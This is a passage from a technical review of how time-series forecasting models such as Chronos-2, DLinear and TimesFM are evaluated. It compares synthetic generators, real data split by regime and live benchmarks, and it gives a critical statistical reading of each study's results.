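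*Foundations without Fundamentals* checked one of its synthetic findings on real measurements. On simulated random walks, Chronos-2 had hardly benefited from a second series that showed the target's future 48 steps early. The real test used hourly flow at two points on the Delaware River about 100 miles apart, where changes upstream reach the lower gauge roughly 14 hours later. The models forecast the lower gauge 14 hours ahead, with and without the upstream data. A second test used NVIDIA's share price and supplied the future price itself as the leading indicator. DLinear trained on each dataset, while Chronos-2 forecast without training. The scores are mean absolute scaled errors, which divide a model's average error by that of a simple reference forecast:

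| Data and model | Without the indicator | With it | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware River, DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 24.2% |
| Delaware River, Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 5.9% |
| NVIDIA, DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 | 62.0% |
| NVIDIA, Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 | 6.3% |

Chronos-2 also underused the indicator on the river data. It gained 5.9% from the upstream gauge, close to its 4% gain on random walks. DLinear, with only 840 parameters, gained more, so the gauge held useful information that Chronos-2 missed. Chronos-2 still did hardly any worse than DLinear, finishing within 1% of it, because it had been the better model without the indicator. The synthetic test correctly predicted which information Chronos-2 would underuse, but it did not predict that Chronos-2 would do worse overall than a simple model.

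The NVIDIA test uses real prices, but it is weaker evidence about practical use because no trader has tomorrow's price as an input. The relation between the two series is therefore as artificial as in the simulation. *Foundations without Fundamentals* also compared forecasts with and without related series on GIFT-Eval, a collection of mostly real datasets. Adding the related series lowered Chronos-2's scaled error from 0.81 to 0.77 and left Moirai's at 0.93. These results could mean that the models fail to use helpful information, or that the datasets contain little of it.

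Failure on a chaotic system predicts much less about performance on real data. Chronos-2 did badly on Wang's Lorenz data, but *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ranks first among the pretrained models compared on three established forecasting benchmarks. Most series in such benchmarks probably don't require a model to follow a chaotic trajectory through several Lyapunov times. Similarly, a model that forecasts the Rössler system poorly from a context too short to show one full turn may still forecast electricity demand well from a context that contains two weeks of daily cycles.

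One synthetic finding carries over almost exactly, because it follows from the model's arithmetic. Wang's pretrained models had identical errors before and after the mean of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process moved. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, prove that any model that standardises each context window and reverses the step afterwards will behave this way. If $f$ is such a model, then for any $a > 0$ and any $b$,

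$$f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b.$$

They confirmed this on real traffic data with the released versions of Chronos-2 and TimesFM. Doubling every value in a window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts, and adding 1,000 to every value changed its error by less than 1%, which they attribute to rounding. This result does not depend on traffic resembling an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

### Does passing predict success?

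In *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the same family of methods on artificial shifts and then on financial markets. These methods adjust a trained network to new data before the outcomes are known. One recomputes the averages and variances that the network uses to standardise its internal signals. A more aggressive one trains the scale and offset parameters applied after standardisation for a few steps. Because the outcomes are still unknown, this training rewards properties such as stable or confident predictions.

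In the first stage, Wu and colleagues added gradual drifts, bursts of noise and sudden changes in the seasonal pattern to the transformer series. Under gradual drift, the aggressive option lowered the error late in the series, where the drift had accumulated, but sudden changes remained hard to handle. The published summary gives only one method for each type of shift, so readers can't tell from it which method handles a given shift best.

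The second stage used daily data on two funds that track US stock indices (SPY and QQQ) and on the euro–dollar exchange rate. Training ended in 2016, and the test period was 2020 to 2025. These are the shares of days on which the network correctly predicted whether the price would rise or fall:

| Method | SPY | QQQ | Euro–dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 50.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
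| Recomputed averages | 49.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Training steps | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.6% |

Six years have about 1,500 trading days, so guessing by coin toss would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Only the 46.3% on QQQ is clearly different from chance. Wu and colleagues also compared daily forecast losses and found that, on both funds, the aggressive option was significantly worse than no adaptation and recomputing the averages was significantly better. They report that recomputing was also better for the exchange rate, but by their own sign convention the test statistic of 4.35 means it was worse.

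Success under gradual drift therefore did not predict success on these markets. This may be mostly because the task also changed, rather than because the artificial drift was unrealistic. The first stage involved forecasting values and rewarded stable forecasts, while the second involved predicting directions and rewarded confident predictions. When the outcome is close to random, greater confidence makes the loss worse even if the market never changes. This would also explain how the aggressive option could have the best accuracy on SPY but a significantly worse loss. A cleaner test would keep the task and objective the same in both stages.

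Bishi and colleagues tuned an adaptation method for Chronos-2 on weekday traffic from 716 road sensors in San Diego. The method lowered the forecast loss by 13.1% on held-out weekdays but raised it by 8.3% on weekends. The weekday improvement did not carry over to weekends even though the road network, forecasting task and loss function were the same.

### A generator built for finance

If a simulated test is more informative when it resembles the intended use, one remedy is to build generators for a particular field. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FinStressTS*, did this for financial returns. They picked six mechanisms from econometrics and gave each of them five settings, which makes 30 test environments:

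| Mechanism | What the experimenter can adjust |
| --- | --- |
| Volatility clustering (GARCH) | persistence, differences between assets, strength of common factors |
| Volatility with daily, weekly and monthly memory | total persistence, weight of the longest memory, noise |
| Heavy tails and outliers | tail thickness, frequency and size of outliers |
| Regime switching | frequency of switches, distance between regimes, memory within a regime |
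| Self-exciting jumps | how strongly one jump triggers others, how fast this fades, size of jumps |
| Rare jumps with long quiet periods | share of quiet periods, jump rate and size |

Each environment contains 50 related series of 2,000 steps, and models forecast one step ahead from the last 96. In the fifth mechanism, for example, the expected number of market-wide jumps $\lambda_t$ depends on the number $N_{t-1}$ that occurred one step earlier:

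$$\lambda_t = \mu + \delta(\lambda_{t-1} - \mu) + \alpha N_{t-1}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes jumps come in bursts, and a larger $\delta$ makes the bursts last longer. The return of asset $i$ is then

$$y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \phi\, y_{i,t-1} + \varepsilon_{i,t} + \gamma_i J_t,$$

where $J_t$ is the total size of the jumps and $\gamma_i$ is the asset's exposure to them.

The simplest trained model, an autoregression on the previous value, had the lowest point error in 27 of the 30 environments. Sun and colleagues conclude that robustness matters more than expressive power in this kind of data. A simpler explanation may be that the equations used to generate the data already contain this autoregression. With rare jumps, which use the same return equation, the number of jumps doesn't depend on the past, so the best point forecast is exactly an autoregression on the previous value. The same is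 true of self-exciting jumps if they are equally likely to go up or down.

In the GARCH environments, the best forecast is a constant. Errors are divided by the standard deviation of the data, so for normally distributed returns a constant forecast should score $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$, and repeating the last value should score $\sqrt 2$ times as much, or 1.128. In the baseline setting, the autoregression scored 0.797 and repeating the last value scored 1.127. PatchTST scored 0.807, about 1% worse than a constant. These environments are useful for testing whether a model avoids finding patterns in noise, but no model could have shown skill at forecasting their returns.

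The settings did change some rankings. DLinear ranked second of 11 in the GARCH baseline but eighth when regimes were persistent, where it did worse than repeating the last value (0.750 against 0.711). DLinear is a linear function of the last 96 values, so it could have represented the winning autoregression, which scored 0.636. It must therefore have failed because of how it was trained or how its inputs were prepared.

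Among models that forecast distributions, DeepAR had the lowest CRPS in 24 of the 30 environments. DeepAR outputs a normal distribution with a changing spread, and Sun and colleagues point out that their volatility generators have the same form. TSFlow, which can represent distributions of almost any shape, did better in three of the five settings with rare jumps. The ranking from one of these settings did not always hold in another. TSFlow had the lower CRPS when the jumps had heavy tails (0.806 against 1.055), but DeepAR did when they came in bursts (0.972 against 1.211).

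We can also calculate how close DeepAR came to the best possible score. Sun and colleagues add up the 50 returns, compute the CRPS for the total and divide it by the total's average absolute value. If the total is normal with mean zero and a known spread, the best possible score is $1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.707$, however much the spread changes over time. DeepAR scored between 0.73 and 0.74 in most settings of the first two mechanisms, which is within about 5% of the optimum.

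The evidence that FinStressTS is realistic comes from the econometric literature, which documents each of the six mechanisms in real returns. Sun and colleagues report no comparison between their simulated series and actual ones, and the GARCH baseline gives some reason to make one. Its ratio of average absolute error to standard deviation is 0.797. This ratio falls below 0.798 when volatility varies, so a value this close to 0.798 suggests that volatility in those series barely varied. A comparison could start with this ratio, the thickness of the tails and the correlation between the sizes of successive movements. Researchers could also test whether models rank in the same order on FinStressTS and on later market data.

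Sun and colleagues warn that good results would not guarantee trading profits, and that other versions of the same mechanisms might change the rankings. The environments are most useful for narrow questions, such as whether a model's uncertainty estimates remain reliable when the data have heavy tails.

### Splitting real data by regime

Researchers can also use real data and group the forecasts by the conditions in which they were made. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for traffic speeds in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. They called a period free-flowing if all its speeds were above 55 mph, congested if all were below 25 mph, and a transition otherwise. They tested three pretrained models on sensors chosen for frequent congestion.

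In the Bay Area data, forecasts up to an hour ahead had an average absolute error of about 3 mph overall and 11 mph in transitions. Chronos-Bolt's 90% intervals covered only 54.9% of outcomes in transitions. Most of the data is free-flowing traffic, so the overall average doesn't show how large the errors in transitions are. *QuitoBench* (2026), which uses records of traffic to computer applications, has a similar imbalance, with three times the error in a category that makes up 12% of the benchmark.

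Wang and colleagues sorted the traffic periods by what happened, which no forecaster could know in advance, and this can make a well-calibrated forecast look poor. If free-flowing traffic has a 10% chance of collapsing within the hour, an interval that covers all free-flow speeds and no others has the correct coverage of 90%. Its coverage would be zero if only the collapses were counted. The intervals were too narrow on average, since coverage was only about 90% in free flow and lower elsewhere, but the 54.9% exaggerates the fault. Sorting by information available when the forecast was made, such as the current speed and the hour of day, would be a fairer test.

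The forecasts probably also had the wrong shape. Speeds on these roads cluster around 18 and 65 mph, much like a double well, but the models' intervals centred on speeds in between, which rarely last. Widening the intervals according to recent misses helped little. Wang and colleagues replaced some of each model's forecast samples with historical outcomes that had followed similar speeds. This raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage in transitions from 54.9% to 71.2%, but also widened the intervals.

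Recurring regimes in real data allow some of the control that a single historical shock does not. Bishi and colleagues compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and one group of sensors with another in three traffic datasets. In seven of these nine comparisons, Chronos-2 and TimesFM did as well or better in the second regime. In every dataset, the Wasserstein distance was largest between peak and off-peak hours, and errors were 28% to 55% lower in off-peak hours. In the San Diego dataset, the distance was smallest between weekdays and weekends, but Chronos-2's error was 29% higher on weekends. Most of this increase came from Saturdays, when the error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays.

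A large distance between two distributions is a poor guide to how much forecasts will suffer, because part of the distance comes from changes in level and scale, which these models remove, and because some regimes are easier to forecast. The evidence that distance and forecast error are entirely unrelated is weaker. With nine comparisons, a rank correlation would be statistically significant only if its magnitude exceeded about 0.7. The measured correlation was −0.47, and it disappeared when Bishi and colleagues scored the models relative to a historical average.

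They also ran the control that Wang's shock experiments lacked. Graph WaveNet, a network that uses the connections between sensors, had a weekend error of 15.6 vehicles per 15 minutes after training only on weekends and 15.4 after training on a random mix of days. After training on the same amount of weekday data, its error was 29.3. This shows on real data that training on the new regime mattered more than the amount of training data. The control was possible only because weekends recur, which provided data from the new regime to train on.

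Pretrained models may already have trained on historical data, even when the data are split by regime, whereas new simulations avoid this problem. Two of the three traffic datasets appear in at least one public pretraining collection, and nobody outside the companies that built Chronos-2 and TimesFM can check whether those models trained on them.

### Scoring forecasts of data that do not exist yet

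A live benchmark removes that doubt by collecting forecasts before the outcomes occur. Wen and colleagues built LiveHouse-TS from 17 public data streams, including river flow, air quality, bicycle hire and the price of Bitcoin. The benchmark scores each model only on outcomes that became available after the model joined. The main results cover ten of the streams over June 2026.

For probabilistic forecasts, the models ranked in nearly the reverse of their order on older benchmarks. Moirai-2.0 had the best average rank (2.3 of 12), while Chronos-2 was at 7.3 and TimesFM at 9.2, behind a classical ARIMA model. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in how well the models withstand drift.

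Their other results make that explanation doubtful. On squared error over the same month, TimesFM ranked first and Chronos-2 second, so drift had not ruined their point forecasts. In the weekly CRPS rankings for weeks 27 to 30, which follow the main test period, first place alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM and TabPFN-TS. A model that could not handle drift would be unlikely to recover within weeks. LiveHouse-TS converts each model's output into a common set of quantiles, and an error or a change in that step could lower CRPS ranks without affecting squared error. The published results don't show whether this happened.

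In one example, the flow of the Potomac River dropped sharply just after the forecasts began, and all the highlighted models adjusted too slowly. They failed on data that no model could have memorised, but nobody can rerun the event with a smaller drop or calculate how much of the drop could have been predicted from the context.

### Which question each method can answer

| Method | Question it can answer | What it gives up |
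| --- | --- | --- |
| Known equations | Did this change cause the error, and how much of the error was avoidable? | Resemblance to the system in use |
| Generator for one field | Which known mechanisms does the model handle, and at what strength? | Mechanisms and interactions that the designer left out |
| Artificial shifts added to real data | Does the model withstand this disturbance against a real background? | The system's own response to the disturbance, and the lowest achievable error |
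| Real data split by regime | In which conditions does the model make its largest errors? | Control over the cause, and often certainty that the data are new to the model |
| Live benchmark | How well do models forecast current data that they cannot have seen? | Repetition, and any choice of when or how the system changes |

Researchers can also use simulation to interpret findings from real data. The conditional means of real outcomes cannot be observed, so the outcomes alone are not enough to determine how much a good forecast should vary. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) therefore generates groups of series with known signal and noise. In the setting representing closing prices, the signal's variance is 1.2% of the noise variance. The optimal forecast's standard deviation is then only about 11% of the series' standard deviation, so a nearly flat forecast can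 be correct for such data.
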